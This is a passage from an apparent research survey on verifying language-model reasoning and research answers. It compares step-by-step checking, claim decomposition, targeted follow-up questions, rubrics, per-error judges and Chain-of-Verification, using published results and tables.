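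The benchmark covers only the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. If a solver finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

Many solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% on the grade-school problems, 18.8% on a harder set called MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Comparing final answers with an answer key would miss all of these errors.

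The idea of judging individual steps comes partly from research on process supervision, which trains a model with feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems in 2022, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on individual steps. Later work often replaced human labels with automatic ones, based for example on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Three verifiers trained in roughly this way averaged F1 scores of 27 to 32 on ProcessBench, against 57 for one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. One likely reason is that wrong steps can still lead to right answers, which makes automatic labels misleading. Human or other step-level labels still matter for this benchmark, according to *Learning Process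 Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Fang and colleagues used no special training. They had ordinary language models check one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs that had passed as context. They compared this with whole-answer checks from the benchmark's public leaderboard on three of its four problem sets. These are the percentages for OlympiadBench, the hardest of the three, with the whole-answer check first in each cell:

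| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | First errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 / 74.9 | 25.4 / 30.1 | 32.7 / 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 / 83.4 | 30.9 / 42.3 | 44.0 / 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0 / 79.9 | 22.4 / 55.0 | 35.9 / 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5 / 84.0 | 33.7 / 49.4 | 48.9 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 / 64.6 | 30.9 / 57.0 | 46.0 / 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1 / 67.2 | 47.3 / 57.6 | 56.8 / 62.0 |

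Across six models and three problem sets, checking by paragraph found more first errors than checking the whole answer in all 18 comparisons, but it also rejected more right solutions in ten of them. For Llama on OlympiadBench, the extra false rejections cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. The average of its rates for finding first errors and accepting right solutions rose only from 60.5% to 60.8%. Its F1 rose by 14.5 points, mainly because F1 is higher when the two rates are closer together. For most of the other models, the average itself rose by several points or more, though someone who mainly wants to avoid false rejections might still prefer the whole-answer check.

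Checking by paragraph also takes more work. OlympiadBench solutions average nearly nine paragraphs, and each needs its own check unless the verifier stops early. *VeryTrace* (2026), which checks steps partly with formal methods, has the same limitation because its number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps.

A fairer comparison would allow the whole-answer check a similar amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues had models check each whole solution eight times and take a majority vote. For the five open models that appear in both papers, checking by paragraph still had a higher F1 in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was Llama on grade-school problems, where eight whole-answer checks scored 82.9 and checking by paragraph scored 78.6.

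Choosing a better verifier made a larger difference than splitting did. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.2 on OlympiadBench with a single whole-answer check, while the best score from checking by paragraph was 65.2. None of the six verifiers that Fang and colleagues tested was a reasoning model of this kind, so their results don't show how much splitting helps such models.

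The paragraphs in ProcessBench are also tidier than the ones models usually write, because Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the breaks so that each paragraph held one complete step. Some of the original solutions had a break after almost every sentence, while others ran many steps together. Checking by paragraph may work less well on text that hasn't been divided this way.

### Extracting only the premises

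PARC, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, gives the verifier much less context. It first asks a language model which earlier steps a given step needs. These premises should be enough to check the step, and none should be removable without making the check impossible. The model then checks each step's arithmetic by looking at that step alone, and its logic by looking only at the step and its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that relies on a faulty premise as what the paper calls an accumulation error.

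Missing a premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, because a step may be impossible to check without all its premises. Three of the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o, found 89% to 98% of the premises, depending on the problem set. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a finer split, asking separately about every pair of steps. This took many more questions, and it was less accurate overall because the models tended to count indirect connections as premises.

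On wrong solutions to grade-school problems, giving GPT-4o only the premises raised the share of faulty steps it recognized from 48% to 55%. For accumulation errors, the share rose from 13% to 45%. Some of that second gain comes from the program, which needs no judgment from the model once the links and the original mistake are known. Accuracy on correct steps fell from 96% to 94%.

Weaker models lost more accuracy when given only the premises instead of all the earlier text. On MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on steps in correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%. Its average accuracy fell from 60% to 55%, even though it recognized more of the errors in naturally wrong solutions.

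Fang and colleagues compared PARC with checking by paragraph on two of the ProcessBench sets, again using F1:

| Verifier | Problem set | Whole answer | PARC | By paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grade-school | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Grade-school | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Grade-school | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
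| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

PARC beat the whole-answer check on MATH but scored slightly below it in two of the three grade-school comparisons. Checking each paragraph with all the earlier text as context did best throughout. Fang and colleagues attribute this to PARC's first stage, which they argue is unreliable at extracting premises from loosely written prose.

The results from Mukherjee and colleagues give some reason to doubt that explanation. Giving three of the larger models reference premises instead of the ones they had picked themselves barely changed accuracy in most cases. On MATH problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 79.5% with the reference premises and 77.3% with its own. The reference premises came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, though human reviewers found problems in only 4 of the 71 they checked. The solutions in ProcessBench may also be harder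 to untangle. PARC's code wasn't available to Fang and colleagues, so the PARC scores in the table come from its creators' public response to reviewers, and differences in prompts could account for part of the gap.

Neither paper varies the size of the parts and the amount of context separately across the full range. The number triangle experiment compares the whole answer only with the smallest parts and the least context, and the paragraph experiment changes both at once. The results support splitting, but they give less evidence about whether part size or context matters more.

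### When the first failure is not the source

A verifier that reads only the earlier text may flag the wrong step. Suppose a solver works out the probabilities of three separate outcomes, one of them slightly too high, and adds them to get 1.1. The verifier might accept each probability as plausible but reject the total because a probability can't exceed 1, even though the addition is correct.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose checking whether each step follows from what came before and whether it is a sound basis for what comes next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, their system splits that step and the next one into smaller pieces and checks them again. It then compares the possible sources of the failure and picks the step that best explains it. The system therefore uses fine splitting only where a coarse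 check gives conflicting results.

Blaming the wrong step often doesn't affect a plain decision to accept or reject, because the solution is rejected either way. It does matter to someone who has to repair the solution, and on ProcessBench, which gives no credit for naming the wrong step.

A verifier may also need the text after a step to judge it. A model that reasons at length may write down a false solution to an equation and discard it two lines later. A verifier that stops at the first apparent mistake would then reject a solution that is sound overall. *OPV* (2025) instructs its verifier to read the entire solution and to count such a step as correct if the model properly corrects it afterwards.

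### Matching the size of claims to the verifier

Research on fact-checking gives the most direct evidence that smaller parts are not always better. Lu, Ziems and colleagues built claims containing one, two, four or more facts each and tested how confidently different verifiers judged them. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities a verifier assigned to "true" and "false", so a verifier that assigned 0.9 to "true" and 0.1 to "false" had a confidence of 0.8.

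The best claim size depended on the verifier. With retrieved passages as evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for Llama 3 8B, two for an older Llama 7B, and four for a small T5 model trained for fact-checking. An instruction to always split claims into single facts would suit only one of these verifiers, Llama 3 8B.

Dynamic decomposition, a method from Lu, Ziems and colleagues, learns when to stop splitting claims. A small neural network decides whether to split a claim. If it does, a language model splits the claim in two, and the network makes the same decision for each new claim. During training, the network receives a reward when the verifier is more confident about the new claims than it was about the original. They used confidence because the new claims had no true-or-false labels, and because its correlation with accuracy was 0.88 across their datasets, claim sizes and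 verifiers.

Despite that correlation, raising the verifier's confidence did not always raise its accuracy. The tests used claims of two and four facts from two AI systems, PerplexityAI and ChatGPT, and three ways of prompting the verifier. On the PerplexityAI claims, accuracy improved by 12 percentage points on average. On the ChatGPT claims, dynamic decomposition made the verifier more confident in all six comparisons with FActScore, a widely used method that splits text into single facts, but less accurate in five. With retrieved passages and four-fact claims, accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. Lu, Ziems and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT claims were too complex for the verifier, so the network learned to produce claims that the verifier judged confidently but often wrongly.

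Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the splitter itself. Their model, which has 8 billion parameters, reads a sentence with the two sentences on either side. It picks out what a verifier can check, replaces words such as "he" with names, notes connections such as cause and time, and then writes the separate claims. It first learned from examples by a much larger model. It then practised with a fixed verifier and earned rewards for correct formatting, for splits that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for claims that met a quality checklist. These are the average results over six tests:

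| Splitting method | Balanced accuracy | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.3% | 22.9 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 64.7% | 1.7 |
| VeriScore | 69.6% | 8.3 |
| Distill and Align Decomposition | 71.4% | 8.1 |

The two methods in the middle of the size range did best. VeriScore, which uses only a prompt with examples, came within two points of the trained splitter, so avoiding very large or very small parts may matter more than training. But the methods also differ in other ways, including which models they use, so size can't explain the whole pattern.

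Very small claims cause several problems. FActScore's claims covered nearly everything in the original text, but human raters found that they overlapped a great deal. Some were trivial, such as a claim that a certain date is a date. Each claim needs its own search and verdict, and searching for a claim that has lost its context may return the wrong evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each small claim had its own matching evidence, but made little difference or reduced accuracy when it didn't.

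Verifiers tend to miss errors in very large claims. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, dynamic decomposition rarely split anything, and the verifier recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a search based on the whole answer is less likely to find the evidence against the false part. With the smaller claims produced by Magomere and colleagues' splitter, the verifier recognized 50% of the unsupported answers, but only 61% of the supported ones. No method reached a balanced accuracy of 57% on these answers, where guessing would give 50%.

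Tuning a splitter to one verifier can also make it perform worse on other kinds of text and with other verifiers. When Magomere and colleagues left out the examples and the checklist and rewarded only correct formatting and the verifier's success, the splitter learned to make fewer, larger claims. Its F1 rose from 67.5 to as much as 72.7 on text like its training data. On a different set of ChatGPT answers, it fell from 68.6 to 64.9 with one version of the reward and to 58.9 with the other. With a verifier not used in training, the full version of the splitter had a higher balanced accuracy than an untrained model in four of six tests, but it did worse than with its original verifier in five of the six.

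## Choosing the questions most likely to expose an error

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and a verifier rarely has time to check them all, so it has to choose which sub-questions to pursue. Choosing at random is the simplest method and gives a baseline for judging more deliberate ones.

### Random checking

Suppose a right answer must meet J requirements, and a wrong answer violates exactly one of them. Each check tests one randomly chosen requirement without error. One check misses the violated requirement with probability 1 − 1/J, so n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − 1/J)ⁿ.

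If one of 50 requirements is violated, ten independent random checks miss the error 82% of the time, and it takes 114 checks to bring that below 10%. That is more than twice the number of requirements, because independent picks often repeat. A verifier that never picks the same requirement twice misses the error with probability 1 − n/50 after n checks, which falls below 10% at 46 checks, nearly the whole list. Random checking works better when the answer contains more errors. If five of the 50 requirements are violated, 22 independent checks are enough to bring the chance of missing all five below 10%.

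A verifier that knows where errors tend to occur can do much better than one that picks requirements at random. Suppose 80% of errors fall evenly on five of the 50 requirements. Checking those five exposes the error 80% of the time, while checking five picked at random from all 50 exposes it 10% of the time. But the other 20% of errors stay hidden however carefully the verifier answers its five questions. A solver who knows which five requirements will be checked can also put an error elsewhere and pass every time.

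Replacing one of the verifier's targeted checks with a random one gives little protection against errors outside its list. The verifier would have only a 2% chance of catching any particular error of that kind, and it would catch about 65% of errors instead of 80%.

### Where research agents go wrong

Before building DeepVerifier, Wan and colleagues studied where agents make mistakes. They ran an open-source agent, Cognitive Kernel-Pro, on 90 tasks that involve gathering information from the web. The runs averaged 33 steps, and about 46 runs ended in a wrong answer. Two annotators separately compared each failed run with a human solution and listed the mistakes, such as missing a key piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. On average, 63% of one annotator's items matched the other's. The merged list had 555 mistakes, or about 12 for each wrong answer.

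The annotators grouped 50 of these mistakes and revised the groups over several rounds into a taxonomy of five classes and thirteen subclasses. The largest class was errors in finding sources, which included consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. The next largest was reasoning errors, which included premature conclusions, misread evidence and overconfident or invented claims. The other three classes were misunderstanding the problem, failed actions and running out of steps.

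With 12 mistakes per wrong answer, finding one should be easier than in the example with a single violated requirement. Not every mistake changes the final answer, though. The annotators listed mistakes only in failed runs, so the taxonomy doesn't show how often successful runs contain the same behavior. An agent may rely on a generic search and still be right, so a verifier that treats generic searches as suspicious may raise a false alarm.

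A taxonomy of one agent's failures may not fit another agent. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, classified 17,409 failed steps from 25 systems. In dedicated research systems and in models with added tools, the most common failure was "knowledge override", in which a model relies on prior knowledge instead of retrieved evidence. Agents built on general frameworks had a broader mix of failures, including failed tool calls.

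A step's position can also help a verifier choose what to check. In the same benchmark, 48.8% of steps failed in the first third of a task's chain of dependencies and 69.3% in the last third, so a verifier that checked a late step would find a failure about 1.4 times as often as one that checked an early step. Some late failures may only repeat earlier ones, like the later sums in the number triangle, so a late check can reveal that an answer is wrong without showing where it went wrong.

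### How DeepVerifier chooses its questions

DeepVerifier uses the taxonomy to pick a few questions about each run. The runs in the study averaged 8.2 million tokens (pieces of words), too many for a language model to read at once, so a model first summarizes each one. For each step, it lists the sources the agent visited and the facts, figures or quotations the agent took from them, without interpreting the material.

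The model then looks through the summary for suspicious behavior and pairs each instance with one likely error from the taxonomy, or reports that it found none. Next, it writes the fewest yes-or-no follow-up questions that would settle whether the answer is right, up to three. Each question is about a particular source.

An agent that can search the web, take screenshots and run code answers the questions in turn. A judge then reads the task, the proposed answer, the summary, the suspected errors and the new findings. It writes a short explanation and scores the answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection.

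In the Oberlin example, suppose the solver took the date of the monograph from a bookseller's page that listed it as "early 1930s". The model could pair that date with the error of relying on a secondary source and ask whether the library catalogue dates the first monograph to 1931. The agent would find 1934 in the catalogue, and the judge would reject Oberlin without anyone checking Graz, the medal or Lisbon.

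This saves three lookups, but it works only if the error leaves a visible trace in the trajectory. Suppose the date was right but the medal had gone to a different Marta Oberlin. The solver would have found the name on the official list of winners, which looks like a good source, so DeepVerifier might never check the medal. A verifier that checked every requirement would at least check it, though it could also confuse the two women.

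### What decomposition added

Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier on GAIA-Web, the part of the GAIA benchmark that requires web browsing, and compared it with two reduced versions. One version judged the answers without looking anything up. The other had an agent with web access judge each answer without the summary, taxonomy or follow-up questions. All three used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

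The paper gives percentages, but they are enough to work out the counts. Accuracy on this benchmark always comes in multiples of one ninetieth, which points to 90 answers. The version without lookups rejected no right answers and was 60% accurate, so it must have accepted 36 wrong ones. Its error recall was one in seven, so those 36 were six-sevenths of the wrong answers, which makes 42 in all. The other published rates fit these totals exactly:

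| | Full system | Without decomposition | Without lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected, of 48 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts, of 90 | 68 | 65 | 54 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 71% | 57% |

Decomposition raised error recall from 48% to 71%. The full system caught ten more wrong answers but rejected seven more right ones, so it gave only three more correct verdicts out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who used only the accepted answers would still notice an improvement, from 67% right without decomposition to 76% with the full system.

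Part of the difference may come from strictness. An agent that judged whole answers but rejected them more readily would also catch more errors and reject more correct answers. Balanced accuracy partly corrects for this, and on that measure the full system scored less than five points higher.

According to Wan and colleagues, both reduced versions caught obvious problems, such as a run that failed to execute, but often missed subtler ones. Without lookups, the judge couldn't tell when an answer relied on an invented fact or a poor secondary source. The agent without decomposition could look things up but tended to solve the whole task again.

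This experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing good questions, because the version without decomposition lacked the summary, the taxonomy and the follow-up questions. A more direct test of targeting would compare DeepVerifier with a system that used the same summary but three random questions about it, or three that a model chose without the taxonomy.

### Sending rejected answers back

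DeepVerifier can also help an agent correct its answer. After a rejection, the judge writes a short reflection and up to three instructions, and the agent tries again. The agent stops when the verifier accepts an answer or after a set number of rounds. The judge may suggest the right answer if the evidence already contains it, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier finding the answer itself.

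On the 165 questions in GAIA's development set, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60.1% in the fourth round and ended at about 59% after ten rounds. Accuracy improved most on web questions, from about 52% to a peak of 63.5%, and rose by at most 2.6 points on the others. On BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 5% to 10% by the second round and ended at 9%.

The early peak comes from the verifier's two kinds of mistake. When the verifier rejects a right answer, the agent tries again and may replace that answer with a wrong one. When it accepts a wrong answer, the process stops and the error stays. Wan and colleagues found that feedback corrected many wrong answers in the first few rounds but few after that. Changes from right to wrong were less common at first but continued in later rounds.

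Wan and colleagues also made 4,646 training examples from checks in which DeepVerifier had reached the right verdict. A small model trained on these and on general agent data gained 5.5 points from ten rounds of feedback, compared with 2.6 points for one trained only on the general data. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) uses a verifier to diagnose failed runs, lets the agent retry with that diagnosis, and trains on the retries that succeed.

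### Rubrics written in advance

DeepVerifier writes its questions after reading the solver's trajectory. A rubric, by contrast, is a list of criteria that someone writes before seeing the answer, often with a weight for each. Each criterion works as a sub-question, such as "Does the response tell the user to call an ambulance?" Every answer is checked with the same questions, so scores are easier to compare, and a misleading trajectory can't change which criteria the verifier checks. But the questions can't be adapted to something odd in a particular answer.

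*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with whole-answer scoring on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. A language model wrote about 13 pass-or-fail criteria for each conversation, and three judges from different companies used them to rank 16 models. When the judges gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most agreed on the exact rank of only 7 models. When they judged each criterion separately, every pair agreed on at least 14. After the researchers removed 35% of the criteria, all three judges agreed on all 16 ranks.

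Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work. They also chose which criteria to remove using the same judges and models as in the later rankings, which probably helped produce the perfect agreement. Whole-answer scoring led to nearly as much agreement, with an average correlation of 0.986 between the judges' rankings.

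A rubric that ranks models well can leave out questions that a verifier needs. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed every criterion that all 16 models passed, because it couldn't distinguish between the models. If all 16 gave a correct drug dose, for example, the rubric would no longer check the dose, and a later answer with a dangerous dose could pass.

A rubric can also hold most of the knowledge that grading requires. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a strong model turned exams into rubrics, and small, cheap judges then gave nearly the same scores as expensive ones. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and a verifier checking an open research question usually has no official answer to use.

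### Finding the gaps in a rubric

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) look for errors that a rubric would miss. Their system has a language model write five draft rubrics, then tests them on sample responses from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion, it subtracts the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's, and it keeps the draft with the highest average difference.

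The system then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and checks whether the rubric covers every explicit requirement in the task. Next, in negative probing, a model writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might still pass. A reviewer, also a language model, sees only the task and one of these responses, and lists the response's defects. Any relevant defect that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. In completeness probing, a model writes a response that meets every criterion, and the reviewer looks for anything a good answer would still need. Finally, the system removes criteria that favor the weak model or that an evasive response could meet.

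Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the generated rubrics matched experts' rubrics when both ranked the same eight responses to a task. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over four benchmarks:

| Stage | Correlation | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
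| After checking the task's requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing weak criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round of additions and removals | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Negative probing gave the largest gain of any single step in the first round, which suggests that looking for bad answers that pass is a good way to find missing questions. Simply asking more questions helped less. Combining all five drafts gave 103 criteria per task and a correlation of 0.402, while the final rubric reached 0.428 with about a third as many criteria. That correlation is still modest, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review the generated rubrics.

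One example shows why removing questions can help. A user writes that a friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts and asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. One criterion in the draft required the response not to reassure the user that the problem is manageable at home. A vague response passes this criterion by not mentioning the subject. After the system removed this and similar criteria, the correlation with the ranking from a physician-written rubric rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

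### How reliably models grade single criteria

Even a well-chosen question is useful only if the verifier answers it correctly. Tkachenko and colleagues compared four models' verdicts with those of experts on over 3,400 response-criterion pairs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 mini, the model they used as a verifier, had a kappa of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.80. The other three, all larger, had kappas of 0.56 to 0.58.

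When GPT-5 mini repeated the task eight times, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. Its disagreements with the experts were therefore mostly consistent, and asking it the same question again would correct few of them.

Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty or wording of the criteria, because people disagree about them too. On a set of 367 criteria, people without expert training agreed with the experts 64% of the time, and GPT-5 mini agreed with them 72.5% of the time. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three financial analysts and three language models grade 4,052 criteria on financial reports. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time on average, and the analysts agreed with one another 81.1% of the time. When the models disagreed with one another, the analysts also disagreed 60% of the time, so disagreement between models can help identify criteria that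 need a human decision.

### Questions drawn from a judge's past mistakes

The questions so far come from a solver's mistakes or from the task itself. In *SESSE*, Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) instead used the mistakes of a judge that had to pick the better of two responses. They first ran the judge on 1,985 pairs with known preferences and collected the pairs it got wrong.

For each mistake, the judge wrote a conditional question, along the lines of "If the request could cause harm, which response refuses more clearly: A, B or not applicable?" A program grouped similar questions into 25 clusters and put the most varied clusters first. For a new pair, the judge picks the relevant clusters, answers their questions one at a time and chooses the response with more votes, or declares a tie if the votes are equal.

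On 1,000 new pairs, this was less accurate than asking each judge for a single overall preference. The accuracy figures leave out the ties:

| Judge | Overall preference | Separate questions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. At ten questions per cluster, the method needed about 282 model calls per pair, compared with one call for an overall preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its best accuracy with only two questions per cluster, so many of those calls were unnecessary for that model.

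Results differed widely between types of request, which the averages don't show. On requests that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.9% to 91.5%, because explicit questions about refusal focused it on what mattered. On requests that sound dangerous but are safe, its accuracy fell by 27% in relative terms, because it applied safety questions that weren't relevant. A question that corrects mistakes in one case can therefore cause them in another where it isn't relevant.

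Lee and colleagues also gave Qwen2-VL-7B the questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2-VL-7B's best accuracy stayed at 66.3%, so better questions didn't help a judge that couldn't answer them well. The questions also depend on the judge and subject used to produce them, so a new judge or subject requires a new set. On mathematics and code, the method lost accuracy mainly because its questions provided no way to run a program or test a derivation.

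SESSE does record how the judge voted on each question, so a reviewer can recheck one doubtful vote without judging both responses again. Lee and colleagues argue that this record justifies the extra work when someone needs to understand a verdict.

### One judge for each type of error

A verifier can also assign a separate judge to each known type of error. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Olympiad-level inequality problems. A simple inequality problem might ask for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A solver might find that (a + b)/√(ab) is 2 when a = b = 1 and 2.5 when a = 1 and b = 4, then conclude that C is 2. The answer is right, but two examples don't prove that the inequality holds for all positive a and b.

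A solution must pass five judges. One checks only the final answer. Another looks for conclusions drawn from a few examples, which Sheng and colleagues call toy cases. A third looks for missing steps and unsupported claims, and a fourth looks for rounded numbers where exact ones are needed. The fifth extracts numerical equations and checks them by running Python code.

As a baseline, Sheng and colleagues asked one general-purpose model to judge the final answer and all four kinds of flaw together. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The specialized judges agreed much better, with an average F1 of 0.93. However, the researchers used the same 80 solutions to choose the model for each judge, so the judges may do less well on new solutions. Some of their advantage over the baseline may also come from better models, since the judge for missing steps had an F1 of 0.50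 with GPT-4o mini and 0.96 with o4-mini.

The average recall of 0.98 also needs care, because it probably isn't error recall. Each judge returns "True" for a sound solution, so recall here seems to mean the share of sound solutions that the judge accepts. The published rates then imply these counts:

| Judge | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Toy cases | 37 of 38 | 36 of 42 |
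| Missing steps | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Rounded numbers | 40 of 41 | 37 of 39 |
| Calculations | 46 of 47 | 10 of 32 |

On this reading, the calculation judge missed about two-thirds of the solutions with calculation errors. On the opposite reading, it would have wrongly rejected about two-thirds of the sound ones, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's test set, where it accepted 93% of solutions. It likely missed some of the errors because its instructions limit it to equations with explicit numbers. It skips algebra and approximate equations, so it can't catch errors in those lines even when it runs the code correctly.

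The other judges still found many problems that comparing final answers would miss. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6% of its solutions passed all five judges. On average across 29 models, 85% of solutions failed the check for missing steps and 60% failed the check for toy cases.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, combined a list of error types with separate checks of each step. Their verifier looks for guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. On a set of 204 competition problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 for identifying flawed solutions rose from 75.9 when it judged the whole solution to 83.4 with this method. Because the method made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

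### Errors that narrow questions miss

A fixed list helps only with the kinds of error on it. A critic or debate opponent can suggest questions about a particular answer, and a proof checker can ask a model to propose specific errors in a particular proof. But some problems are hard to see in any single part of an answer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested two models on research answers and trajectories with deliberately introduced flaws. Checking small parts worked better for omitted evidence and steps that made no progress, while reading the whole response worked better for answers that drifted off topic and for shallow reflection.

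A verifier could check the reasoning step by step and also judge the solution as a whole, since the two methods tend to miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a step-by-step system with a judge that reads the whole solution, and either could decline to accept an answer. The judge accepted 14 wrong answers, and the step-by-step system accepted 9. Of the answers the judge accepted, the step-by-step system declined 52, and 10 of those were wrong. Requiring both to accept an answer would therefore remove those 10 errors from the judge's accepted answers, along with 42 right ones.

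## Answering each sub-question: independence, wording and evidence

A verifier can choose the right question and still answer it wrongly if it is misled by the solver's draft, the wording of the question, or evidence that belongs to a different claim. Researchers have tested these effects most often in fact-checking, where splitting a text into small claims improved results in some studies but made no difference or did some harm in others.

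### Answering without the draft in view

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions of Chain-of-Verification, the 2023 procedure in which a model writes and answers questions about its own draft, then revises it. The versions differ in what the model has in its context while it answers. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers in one response, with the draft still in context. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions from a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, which also leaves out the other answers. The factor-and-revise version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft before revising.

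All versions used Llama 65B, a model from 2023. The first two columns give the share of correct names in lists, such as politicians from a given city or Mexican animated horror films. The third is an automatic estimate of the share of biography statements that Wikipedia supports.

| Version | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
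| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft from the model helped in every comparison, probably because a model tends to repeat a false statement that is in its context. Answering each question without the other answers in context mattered less, since the two-step and factored versions performed about equally well. Explicitly comparing the answers with the draft produced the largest single gain in the biographies. A model may give the right date when asked and still leave the wrong one in the text if no step compares the two.

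The model could also recall facts that it got wrong in its lists. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. ChatGPT, for example, included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked separately. Making a list requires finding people who fit, while each individual question supplies the person, so much of the gap between the two percentages may arise because checking is easier than solving.

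The revised lists also lost some correct names. Between the draft and the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per list fell by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, while the average number of correct names fell by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Hiding the draft can't fix a mistake that the model would make again from memory. In the medical-image experiment, most second attempts still agreed with the original mistake even when the first answer was hidden. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about engineering, where Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers if the model has no outside data. A verifier from another model family or a search tool may help. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, was more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on the rarest facts in the biographies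 but less accurate on more common ones.

### Giving the verifier one claim to attack

*Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026) describes a more recent design, for a system in which a lead agent divides a long task among several other agents. The previous version gave reviewers separate contexts so that they wouldn't adopt the lead agent's assumptions. The Apodex Team argues that this separation isn't enough, because a reviewer that solves the whole problem again can make new errors, leaving the lead agent with two unreliable accounts to reconcile.

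In version 1.1, a verifier receives one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement that applies, such as a file format. It must try to refute the claim, and can do so by looking for counterexamples, consulting a different kind of source, or checking a name, date, number or formula. It then reports which claim is in doubt, what it found against the claim and what needs repair, so the lead agent can reopen only that part of the work. The system runs more checks on claims that are weak or disputed, or that support much of the final answer.

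In the Marta Oberlin example, the verifier might receive the claim that her first monograph appeared in 1931 and the bookseller's page it came from, but not the record of the solver's search.

This design shows the verifier the proposed answer, which Chain-of-Verification would hide. A verifier that reads "1931" before it searches may accept a weak source that agrees, whereas one given only the question "When did Oberlin's first monograph appear?" has to find a year itself. The instruction to attack should offset this bias towards agreement, but it may also lead the verifier to raise unfounded objections and reject correct answers.

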